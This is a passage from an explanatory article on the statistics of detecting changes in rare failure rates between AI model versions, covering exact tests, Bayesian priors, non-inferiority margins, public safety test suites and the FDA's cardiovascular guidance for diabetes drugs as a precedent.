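Most of the benefit of running more trials of the old version comes early, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only about 120 new-version trials. With fewer than about 780 old-version trials, the old version's rate is so uncertain that no number of new-version trials gives 80% power. A developer who plans to retire a model should therefore test it thoroughly first, or keep a copy that can still run.

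A different test can do better when the old sample is so large that the developer can treat the old rate as exact. If nothing has changed, the new version must then fail exactly 1% of the time, and the threshold can use the smaller scatter of a 1% rate. The 2% rate matters only for the power:

$$n_1 = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx 980$$

That is less than half of 2,316. For a halving from 1%, the number falls from about 4,670 to 2,590. The figure of 980 is a little too low because it relies on few failures. The developer would expect about 10 failures if nothing had changed and, by an exact calculation, would need at least 17 to call the rise significant. A version with a true rate of 2% would reach 17 failures about 75% of the time.

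The saving depends on the old rate still being the right comparison. Kalra and Paddock faced this problem in *Driving to Safety* when they calculated how many miles it would take to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. They treated the human death rate as exactly 1.09 per 100 million miles. Even so, a one-sided test with 80% power would need about 11 billion miles to show a 20% lower rate, or roughly 500 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars. The same test would need 215 billion miles to show a 5% lower rate.

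Kalra and Paddock call this a best case, because nobody knows the human rate exactly. One year's figures are an estimate, official records miss many injuries and crashes, and human driving keeps changing. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a larger sample would not correct for that change. For deaths, random error is the smallest of these problems, since a year with about 32,700 deaths has a relative standard error of about half a percent.

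AI developers face similar drift when users' requests change or when they replace the grader (the model, program or person that labels each reply as a failure or not). Suppose a stricter grader would have put the old version's rate at 1.2% instead of 1%. A new version that was no worse would then reach the threshold of 17 failures about 9% of the time, up from about 2%. Developers who want to reuse a large old sample can avoid part of this problem by regrading the old replies with the current grader. They can also run some new trials of the old version on current prompts to test whether the old rate still applies.

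### What eight public test suites could detect

Kaur applied this power calculation to eight public test suites to find how often each would detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, so no suite reached 80%. The table lists four of the suites, with the number of failures expected across both versions at the assumed rates.

| Suite | Prompts | What it tests | Expected failures | Power |
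|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Refusal of harmless requests | 3.8 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Responses to harmful requests | 6.0 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Responses to harmful requests | 7.8 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (a Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Multiple-choice safety questions | 31.5 | 59.3% |

Kaur used a one-sided test and simulated each comparison 8,000 times. Reaching 80% power with that test requires 3,679 prompts per version, or about 55 failures in total. Even the largest suite would produce little more than half that many failures. The two-sided test used in the earlier tables would have even lower power, roughly 15% for AdvBench and 47% for SafetyBench.

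These percentages mainly reflect the size of the suites and reveal little about their quality, because Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all eight and only the number of prompts differed. The rates came from published estimates, which Kaur describes as sparse. The suites also measure different things. XSTest counts refusals to answer safe questions as failures, and SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, so neither measures how often a model writes something harmful. Kaur puts the suites on the same scale because developers cite all of them to support similar claims about deployment.

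The same suites are much better at detecting changes in common failures. When Kaur assumed a failure rate of 8% and again tested for a halving, half of the suites had adequate power. By the formula, a one-sided test needs about 430 prompts per version, so AdvBench is large enough and HarmBench is slightly too small. Kaur also points out that comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate, so a suite too small for the comparison may still give a useful limit.

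Detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% requires about 37,000 prompts per version, even with a one-sided test, which is nearly 18 times the size of the largest suite. A developer could reach that total by running each existing prompt many times, but 70 replies to each of 520 prompts give less information than 36,400 independent trials.

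## Which statistical tests work when there are only a few failures?

The sample-size formulas approximate the spread of failure counts with a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. This works tolerably for the running example of 10 failures against 20, where every test below gives a p-value between 0.066 and 0.099 and none shows a significant change. With 5 failures against none, the result is significant under some reputable tests but not others.

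### Where the normal approximation fails

The usual 95% interval around a count of $k$ failures runs from about $k-1.96\sqrt{k}$ to $k+1.96\sqrt{k}$, so its lower end is negative when there are one to three failures. For example, two failures in 1,000 trials give an interval for the failure rate from −0.08% to 0.48%. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the rate is known to be exactly 0%.

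Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should stop using these intervals for small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated 100-question tests for models whose true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

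Rare failures make this much worse, even in larger samples. If the true rate is one in 1,000, then 1,000 trials produce no failures 37% of the time, and the resulting zero-width interval misses the true rate. Overall, the "95%" intervals contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. The "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title is therefore too low a threshold for rare behaviors, and Bowyer and colleagues say that no fixed cutoff exists.

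They recommend the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate that fits the data, given the scatter that rate would produce. It never goes below zero, and for no failures in 1,000 trials it runs from 0 to 0.38%.

The normal approximation can also give misleading results when comparing two versions. Suppose the old version has no failures in 9,000 trials and the new one has a single failure in 1,000. The two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.003. But the new version had a tenth of all the trials, so if nothing had changed, a single failure would occur in the new version one time in ten. The test can also be too conservative. With 1,000 trials per version and a true failure rate of one in 1,000 for both, it raises a false alarm about 1.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

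### How surprising is a 10–20 split?

A simple alternative takes the total number of failures as given and asks how they would divide between the versions. If nothing has changed and both versions had the same number of trials, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 10 or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 4.9%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way gives a p-value of 0.099. This is the *conditional binomial test*. With $a$ failures in $n_0$ old trials and $k$ failures in total, the probability to double is

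$$\sum_{i=0}^{a}\binom{k}{i}q^i(1-q)^{k-i},\qquad q=\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}$$

when the old version has fewer failures than its share of the trials would predict.

*Fisher's exact test* refines the coin toss. It treats the 30 failures as a random draw from the 2,000 trials, so that no trial can fail twice:

$$P(a)=\binom{n_0}{a}\binom{n_1}{k-a}\Big/\binom{n_0+n_1}{k}$$

Summing the probabilities of 10 or fewer failures from the old version and doubling the total gives 0.096. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, notes that this distribution approaches the binomial as the number of trials grows and the number of failures stays fixed. The two tests therefore give nearly the same result for rare behaviors.

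The binomial version also gives an interval for the rate ratio. The new version produced 20 of the 30 failures, and an exact 95% interval for that share runs from 47% to 83%. Dividing each limit by one minus that limit gives an interval of 0.89 to 4.8 for the ratio, slightly wider than the 0.94 to 4.3 from the logarithmic formula.

When the sample sizes differ, the test is the same except that, if both versions fail at the same rate, each failure's chance of coming from the older version equals that version's share of the replies. For example, the reconstructed extremism counts are roughly 2 failures in 200,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 32 in 700,000 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 produced two ninths of the replies, so at equal failure rates about 7.6 of the 34 failures would be expected to come from it. The chance of 2 or fewer is 1.1%, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.022.

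### The smallest result that can be significant

The coin toss also shows how few failures can ever be enough. The most lopsided result possible puts all $k$ failures in one version, and with equal trial numbers its two-sided p-value is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

The p-value is 0.125 for four failures, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. A developer whose old version never failed therefore needs at least six failures from the new one to get a p-value below 0.05. For 5 failures against 0, Fisher's test gives 0.059 with 100 trials per version and 0.062 with 1,000. The number of trials makes much difference only in very small samples, such as 20 trials per version, where the p-value is 0.047.

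The same calculation gives the minimum for other old counts, when failures are rare and both versions have the same number of trials.

| Old failures | New failures needed | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 |

Yang and Wang (2026) ran into this limit in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave the model Opus 5 descriptions of steel beams loaded beyond collapse and counted how often it rejected them as impossible. After they clarified the wording, rejections rose from 0 of 20 to 5 of 20. Because they used the same beams both times, the comparison needs a test for paired data, and in that test five changes all in one direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625.

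Unequal trial numbers greatly change the minimum number of failures needed to show a rise. If the new version has 700,000 trials and the old one has 200,000, it takes 15 failures in the new version and none in the old. If the sample sizes are reversed, three failures in the new version are enough.

When planning a test, the developer has to run enough trials that the expected number of failures exceeds the minimum. Suppose a behavior goes from practically never occurring to occurring in one in 1,000 trials. An 80% chance of seeing at least six failures requires an expected count of about 7.9, or about 7,900 trials per version.

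### What Fisher's guarantee costs

Fisher's test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but the actual rate is usually well below that because failures come in whole numbers. With 30 failures in total, a 10–20 split gives a p-value of 0.096, and the next possible split, 9–21, gives 0.041. If both versions have a failure rate of 1.5% and each is run 1,000 times, the false-alarm rate is about 3%, averaged over the failure totals that could occur.

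Statisticians call such a test conservative, and it misses more real changes. If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, Fisher's test on 1,000 trials per version detects the change about 38% of the time, compared with about 45% for the two-proportion test. Fisher's test needs about 2,500 trials per version to reach 80% power, rather than the 2,316 that the two-proportion test needs.

Fisher's test loses more power in small samples. Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007), in *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller*, calculate that detecting a difference between 3% and 20% takes 60 trials per group with Fisher's test and 52 with better alternatives. They conclude that researchers should practically never use Fisher's test. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, compared it with a test designed to have the highest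 possible average power. Fisher's average power was about 10 percentage points lower with 20 participants and about 1 point lower with 300. Those averages cover every combination of high and low rates, and the gap can be larger when both rates are low. With 300 participants and true rates of 1% and 7%, Fisher's test had 70% power and the optimized test had 80%.

The *mid-p* version of Fisher's test recovers most of the loss by counting only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. It gives p-values of 0.069 for 10 against 20, close to the 0.066 of the two-proportion test, and 0.031 for 5 against 0. However, it no longer guarantees the 5% limit. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) cites calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and shared rate, and the mid-p test typically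 stayed within the limit in 90% to 95% of them. Baas and colleagues prefer it among tests without a strict guarantee when the samples are too large for their own method.

### Barnard, Boschloo and the quarrel over the total

*A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (Barnard, 1945) proposed a test that keeps the guarantee without fixing the total number of failures. It adds up the probabilities of all pairs of failure counts, one from each version, that are at least as extreme as the observed pair. That sum depends on the unknown failure rate that the versions share if nothing has changed, so the test computes the sum for every possible rate and reports the largest. Tests of this kind are called *unconditional* because they do not condition on the total.

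Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, illustrate the advantage of Barnard's test over Fisher's with a vaccine trial in which 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 others caught influenza. The one-sided p-value is 0.064 by Fisher's test and 0.034 by Barnard's. Barnard's test lets the total number of infections vary, which allows many more possible results. Its p-values therefore come in finer steps, and its actual false-positive rate is closer to the 5% limit.

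Fisher's test raises fewer false alarms than intended, so Boschloo (1970), in *Raised conditional level of significance for the 2 × 2‐table*, relaxed its threshold until the worst-case false-alarm rate reached the intended level. In small samples the threshold can often double. At 1,000 trials per version it hardly changes, because the worst case is then a shared failure rate above 40%, where the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test is already close to the intended level. A failure rate that high is implausible for a behavior seen in 1.5% of trials. A correction by Berger and Boos, which Fay and Hunsberger describe, searches only the shared rates that are compatible with the data and adds a tiny penalty for the restriction.

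| Test | Two-sided p for 10 against 20 |
|---|---|
| Two-proportion (normal approximation) | 0.066 |
| Fisher, mid-p | 0.069 |
| Barnard, ranking results by the two-proportion statistic | 0.071 |
| Boschloo | about 0.09 |
| Boschloo, with the Berger–Boos correction | about 0.07 |
| Fisher | 0.096 |
| Conditional binomial | 0.099 |

The disagreement becomes serious at the lowest counts. By Barnard's test, even 4 failures against 0 is significant, with a p-value just under 0.05 at 1,000 trials per version. Yet if both versions fail equally often, four failures will all come from the same version one time in eight. Both figures are correct, because Barnard's test measures false alarms across all possible totals, not just totals of four. Totals of three or fewer can never trigger an alarm, so the test can allow more false alarms at totals of four. Its error rate is right over a long series of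 comparisons, but most of those may have too few failures to show anything.

Yates thought this was the wrong standard for judging a single result. He argued that a fair p-value should take the total number of failures into account, because the total shows how much evidence there is, even though it shows almost nothing about which version is worse. By this account, Barnard conceded the point in 1949. Many statisticians have since preferred Barnard's original test, mainly because it has more power.

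Yates's argument is hard to answer when a developer already has four failures in hand and so knows the total. The mid-p test is a reasonable compromise for routine use. It requires 5 failures against 0, while Barnard's test requires 4 and Fisher's requires 6. If a false alarm would be damaging, such as when a developer publicly reports a regression, Fisher's guarantee may be worth the lost power. The developer has to choose the test before seeing the counts, because choosing among seven p-values afterward is another source of false alarms.

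### Intervals for the difference

The interval for the change also has versions suited to small counts. *Newcombe's method* builds one from the two Wilson intervals. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper Wilson limits of each rate, and let $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ be the observed rates. The limits for the change are

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_0-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_0-\hat p_0)^2}$$

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_0+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_0-l_0)^2}$$

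For the running example, the Wilson intervals are 0.54% to 1.83% and 1.30% to 3.07%. Combining them gives a change between −0.09 and +2.16 percentage points. The *Miettinen–Nurminen method* tests each possible difference using the pair of rates with that difference that best fits the data. Its interval contains the differences that the test does not reject, which here run from −0.07 to +2.18. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found the two methods comparable in coverage and precision. The simple interval, −0.06 to +2.06, is close to both because 10 and 20 failures are enough for it to work.

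If one version fails 5 times in 1,000 trials and the other never fails in 1,000, the simple interval for the difference in failure rates is 0.06 to 0.94 percentage points, and Newcombe's is 0.02 to 1.17. Newcombe's upper end is more believable, but his interval excludes zero while Fisher's p-value is 0.062. A report that gives both Newcombe's interval and Fisher's p-value would seem to contradict itself.

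Such clashes can arise within one test. Fay and Hunsberger describe a comparison of 7 in 262 with 30 in 494. The usual two-sided Fisher test gives a p-value of 0.04996, but the matching interval for the odds ratio includes 1. They recommend using intervals with equal error on both sides and the p-value from the same procedure. The doubled p-values used here follow that advice.

### The Bayesian comparison

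A Bayesian analysis, unlike a p-value, gives the probability that the new version is worse, given the data. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing what the analyst believes about each rate before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta($\alpha,\beta$), which acts roughly like $\alpha$ failures and $\beta$ successes seen earlier. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is

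$$\text{Beta}(\alpha+k,\ \beta+n-k)$$

A computer then draws thousands of pairs of rates from the two posteriors and counts how often the new version's rate is higher. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small tests, starting from Beta(1,1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. In the running example, the posteriors are Beta(11,991) and Beta(21,981), and there is about a 97% probability that the new version is worse.

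That sounds stronger than a p-value of 0.066, but it comes from the same data. The calculation assumes that the rates differ and that the new version had a 50% chance of being the worse one, so it gives no weight to the possibility that nothing changed. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof by Altham that the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test matches the result of a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors against the suspected change, as if the old version had already failed once and the new one had already succeeded once.

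The next table shows how much the prior matters. Beta(0.5,0.5) is the Jeffreys prior, the source of the smoothing rule that adds half a failure.

| Prior | 10 v 20: chance new is worse | 10 v 20: median ratio | 0 v 5: chance new is worse | 0 v 5: median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Fisher's test | 95% | 1.8 | 97% | 7 |
| Beta(1,1) | 97% | 1.9 | 98% | 8 |
| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 97% | 2.0 | 99% | 23 |

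With 10 failures in the old version and 20 in the new, the choice of prior hardly changes the result. With 0 and 5, the direction of the change is the same under both priors, but the estimated ratio is nearly three times as large under one as under the other, even though textbooks describe both as neutral. The ratio depends so heavily on the prior because the data don't show how close to zero the old rate is.

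Beta(1,1) is also an odd prior for a rare behavior, since it gives only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. After no failures in 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is about 0.1%. If the true rate is one in 100,000, that estimate is about 100 times too high.

### Should the prior come from the previous version?

The version already in service is the obvious source of a better prior. Its record shows at least the order of magnitude of the failure rate, which a flat prior ignores, and almost any information helps when the new version has produced only two or three failures. Bowyer and colleagues accept that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but they use flat ones. The narrower interval is trustworthy only if the prior is right, and analysts seldom have grounds to know that.

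The objection is stronger when the purpose is to detect change. Suppose the developer uses the old version's 10 failures in 1,000 trials as the prior for the new version. If the new version then fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, its estimated rate is 30 in 2,000, or 1.5%. This is the same pooled rate used under the null hypothesis, so using this prior amounts to assuming that the rate did not change. Giving the old data a tenth of their weight raises the estimate to 21 in 1,100, or 1.9%, but the data provide no basis for choosing a tenth.

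A better way to use history is to set a prior on the size of the change. Hateful content in ChatGPT's replies rose or fell by a factor of between 2 and 3.3 at each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A developer might therefore assume that the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one is centered on 1 and has a 95% chance of lying between 1/3 and 3. If the old version had 10 failures and the new one had 20, this prior would lower the estimated ratio from 2.0 to 1.6, with an interval from 0.86 to 3.0, and give a 93% chance that the new version is worse. The prior accounts for the luck that often contributes to large observed changes, without assuming that the rate stayed the same.

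Even this prior pulls the estimate toward no change, and the pull is strongest where failures are fewest, which is where a regression in a severe behavior could go unnoticed. It also assumes that the new version changed about as much as earlier ones did, which may be false if the training method is new. A developer who uses such a prior should also publish the result under a flat prior. If the two results lead to different decisions, there are too few failures to choose between them, and the developer needs more trials.

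## What would show that the new version is no worse?

If "no significant difference" counts as proof that a new version is as safe as the old one, a developer can make the new version more likely to pass by running fewer trials. When the failure rate has tripled from 1% to 3%, the two-proportion test misses the change about 11% of the time with 1,000 trials per version and about 86% of the time with 100.

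To show that the new version is no worse, the developer reverses the burden of proof and assumes that it may be unacceptably worse unless the data rule this out. Whether they do depends on an *upper bound*, which is the highest true rate, or the largest true worsening, still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

### No failures at all

The upper bound is easiest to calculate for a version that never failed. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which its chance falls to 5%:

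$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30. At 30 trials, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

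Kaur applies the exact formula to public test suites. No failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench would put the failure rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. No failures on 2,100 prompts would put it below 0.14%, or about one in 701. A single failure would raise the bound only from about 3/n to 4.7/n, which is about 0.9% for 520 prompts.

Treating the upper bound as an estimate of the failure rate can make comparisons misleading. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations and decisions. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 trials and the new one never fails in 1,000. If the developer records 0.1% for the old version and the rule-of-three bound of 0.3% for the new one, the new version appears three times worse, even though it failed less often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have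 been Observed* describes mixing estimates and bounds in this way as a source of incoherent comparisons.

It also points out that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic. If 1,000 replies contain no failures in any of ten categories, adding the ten bounds gives 3%, while the bound for a failure of any kind, calculated directly from the same replies, is 0.3%.

### When both versions have clean runs

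If each version completes 2,100 trials without a failure, neither rate is likely to be above 0.14%, so the new version is unlikely to be more than 0.14 percentage points worse. But these results don't constrain the ratio between the rates. The old rate could be one in a million and the new rate one in 1,000, or the reverse. The conditional test depends on how failures are divided between the versions, so with no failures its interval for the ratio runs from zero to infinity.

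Even a tenfold rise can easily go undetected. If the failure rate goes from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, there is a 79% chance of seeing no failures in 2,100 trials of each version, compared with 96% if the rate had stayed the same.

### How much should a clean run change anyone's mind?

Kaur measures the value of a clean run with a *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the result if the model has an unacceptable failure rate $p_u$, divided by its probability if the model has an acceptable rate $p_s$:

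$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unacceptable by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 means the result should barely change the odds.

If the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a model at the unacceptable rate has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, and a model at the acceptable rate has a 77% chance. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would therefore lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to only 44% after seeing no failures. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

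Kaur uses "false-certification probability" for the chance that an unacceptable model passes. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 trials if the behavior occurs in 1% of trials, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. Solving the rule of three for $n$, the number of trials, gives approximately these numbers.

Requiring zero failures also often rejects versions that are well under the 1% limit. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a version would need a rate of about 0.075%, roughly a thirteenth of the limit.

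In one of Kaur's comparisons, where the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. This is less surprising than it sounds because both results favor the better model. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 trials. By Kaur's formula, one failure counts against the model only if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. If that rate is 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse one, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3%.

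How small the ratio should be depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the threshold from how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. If it would be 100 times worse and the odds start out even, a clean run must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The starting odds matter as much as the stakes. A developer who starts at ten to one that the model is acceptable needs only a factor of 10, or 458 trials at a rate of 1%. But the developer needs separate evidence for those starting odds, or they have assumed part of the conclusion.

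Better tests can replace a large number of prompts. Suppose skilled attackers can make an unacceptable model fail in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. By Kaur's calculation, one unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure at the 0.1% rate. If the attackers would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, five unsuccessful campaigns shift the odds by slightly less than a factor of 9. Each campaign counts as one trial even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt based on earlier replies. To estimate the 90% figure, the developer must try the same attack on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports doing so.

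### Why a limit is easier to show than a comparison

In some cases, 299 trials are enough to show that a version's failure rate is below 1%, but detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% between versions takes 3,679 trials per version with a one-sided test. The comparison takes more trials partly because both rates are uncertain, whereas a limit is a fixed number. The difference is also large because 299 trials are enough only when the version's true rate is far below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, showing with 80% power that it is below 1% takes roughly 2,000 trials, which is still far fewer than the 7,358 needed in total to compare two versions.

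An upper limit on the new version's rate is sometimes enough to compare the two versions. If years of data put the old version's rate at almost exactly 1%, 520 trials of the new version without the behavior show that it is better, since its rate is probably below 0.57%. For most rare behaviors, nobody knows the old rate that well, so the developer has to put a bound on the change in rate between versions.

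### Non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers do this with a *non-inferiority test*. Before running any trials, they choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening that they will accept as no worse in practice. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least the margin $\delta$:

$$p_1-p_0 \ge \delta$$

Evaluators reject the hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least the margin $\delta$, and call the new version non-inferior, if the upper end of the confidence interval for the worsening is below $\delta$. With too little data, the new version will not pass this test, because the interval will be wide and extend past the margin.

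The number of trials follows from the earlier sample-size formula, with the margin in place of the change to detect. If both versions have the same true rate $p$, the number per version for 80% power is

$$n = 7.85\times\frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

For a failure rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the test requires about 6,200 trials per version. Using a one-sided 95% bound instead of the usual two-sided interval would reduce this to about 4,900. With 6,200 trials per version and 62 failures from the old version, the new version would pass with 70 failures but not with 71.

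The test is easier to pass if the new version is really better and much harder if it is slightly worse. In the next table, the old rate is still 1% and the margin is still half a percentage point.

| True new rate | Trials per version for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,170 |
| 1.0% | 6,200 |
| 1.2% | 19,000 |
| 1.5% or more | No number is enough |

A margin can also be a ratio, in which case the upper end of the interval for the rate ratio must be below a limit $M$. The required number of failures across both versions is $4\times7.85/(\ln M)^2$, which is the event-count formula from clinical trials with $M$ in place of the ratio to detect. A limit of 1.3 requires about 456 failures, or 228,000 trials per version at a failure rate of 0.1% and 22.8 million at one in 100,000. Detecting a doubling requires only about 70 failures, so ruling out a 30% rise takes many more trials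 than catching a large regression. If neither version fails at all, a ratio margin can't be met, however many trials are run.

### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system for testing AI agents in which each test ends in pass, fail or, when there is too little data, inconclusive. When the standard is a fixed success rate, an agent passes if the whole Wilson interval for its success rate is at or above the standard and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a standard of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 90% of trials is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. This is a proper bound test because too few trials cannot produce a pass.

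When comparing versions, by contrast, the new version passes if the difference is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of a chosen size. This is better than relying on non-significance alone, but it doesn't set a limit on how much worse the new version could be.

Bhardwaj's formula gives 1,824 trials per version to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 2% with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. Suppose the old version fails 18 times and the new one 29 times. The one-sided p-value is 0.053, so the new version passes. But the 95% upper bound on the rise is about 1.2 percentage points, so the data don't rule out the one-point rise the developer wanted to detect.

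The pass rule offers some protection. If the rate really rose by one point, the new version would pass about 20% of the time. At the planned sample size, and if the developer guessed the old rate correctly, the rule is equivalent to a non-inferiority test with an 80% upper bound instead of the usual 95%. Planning for 95% power would raise the bound to 95%, but would require about 3,200 trials per version. Calculating the upper bound directly is simpler and doesn't depend on the developer's guess.

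The fail rule requires both a significant difference and an observed worsening of at least the chosen size. If the true worsening is exactly that size, the observed one will be smaller about half the time. The probability of a fail verdict is then about 50%, although Bhardwaj states as a theorem that the test has its full planned power. In the example, a new version with 30 to 36 failures would be significantly worse but get an inconclusive verdict.

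In Bhardwaj's design, a person reviews the release when the verdict is inconclusive, and most small tests of rare behaviors should end in that verdict. Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 trials per scenario for routine use, but 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

### Who should set the margin?

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues proposed ways to measure how much a modified model's behavior has changed. They left the threshold for calling it a new model to policy and law. Choosing a non-inferiority margin is the same kind of judgment.

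The choice of margin should start from the number of people it would affect. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, even a margin of half a percentage point would allow 12.5 million extra failures daily. A ratio limit of 1.3 on a base rate of 0.1% would allow 750,000. The developer gains from an early release and so has a reason to judge such numbers generously, so for severe harms there is a good case for having a regulator or an independent body set the margin.

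Developers can abuse a margin without choosing an obviously large one. Reusing a half-point margin for a behavior with a base rate of 0.1% would let the rate rise nearly sixfold, and by the formula, the test would need only about 630 trials per version. A developer who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always find one that the new version meets. Increases can also accumulate across releases. If each release may have up to 1.3 times the rate of the last, five releases could raise the rate by a factor of 3.7. Comparing every release with the same reference version prevents this.

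Careless measurement can also let a worse model pass. If a grader misses half of all failures, a rise from 1% to 1.8% looks like a rise from 0.5% to 0.9%, which is within a half-point margin. Such errors usually hide differences, which hurts a researcher trying to find one but helps a developer trying to pass a non-inferiority test. Running the same test on a model known to be worse would show whether the test can detect a regression at all.

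### The limits for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration once set explicit margins for a rare harm. Its *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that companies compare heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events in patients on a new diabetes drug with those in a control group. Before applying for approval, a company should show that the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, that trial was generally unnecessary.

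With equal groups and no true difference in risk, a limit of 1.8 takes about 91 events for 80% power, compared with 456 for a limit of 1.3. The two stages therefore let a drug reach patients on moderate evidence, with most of the data collected afterward. An AI developer could do the same by applying a loose limit before release and a tighter one to real traffic afterward. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the first stage would need about 45,000 trials per version.

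The FDA did not treat an upper limit below 1.8 as sufficient, and warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even then. With equal groups, an interval that narrow around 1.5 would take about 480 events and would run from about 1.25 to 1.8, so the drug would almost certainly be raising the risk. A non-inferiority test can therefore pass a version that is demonstrably worse, as long as it is not worse by more than the margin.

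The guidance also recommended that an independent committee judge each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and that companies include higher-risk patients so that the trials would produce enough events. It did not explain the choice of 1.8 and 1.3.

The FDA withdrew these recommendations in 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), reported that none of the completed cardiovascular trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events (caused by blocked blood flow), and that some had found a reduced risk. The FDA's advisers preferred to require further trials in response to specific warning signs rather than for every drug. The draft instead recommended minimum amounts of exposure, including 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in late-stage trials. By the rule of three, seeing no events in that much exposure would rule out a rate above about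 7.5 per 10,000 patient-years, but it would not establish the ratio of the drug's event rate to that of any other treatment.

This history only partly supports relaxing such tests in AI. The FDA had a decade of large trials to support its change in policy, whereas the published failure rates for ChatGPT rose and fell by large factors between successive versions.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code

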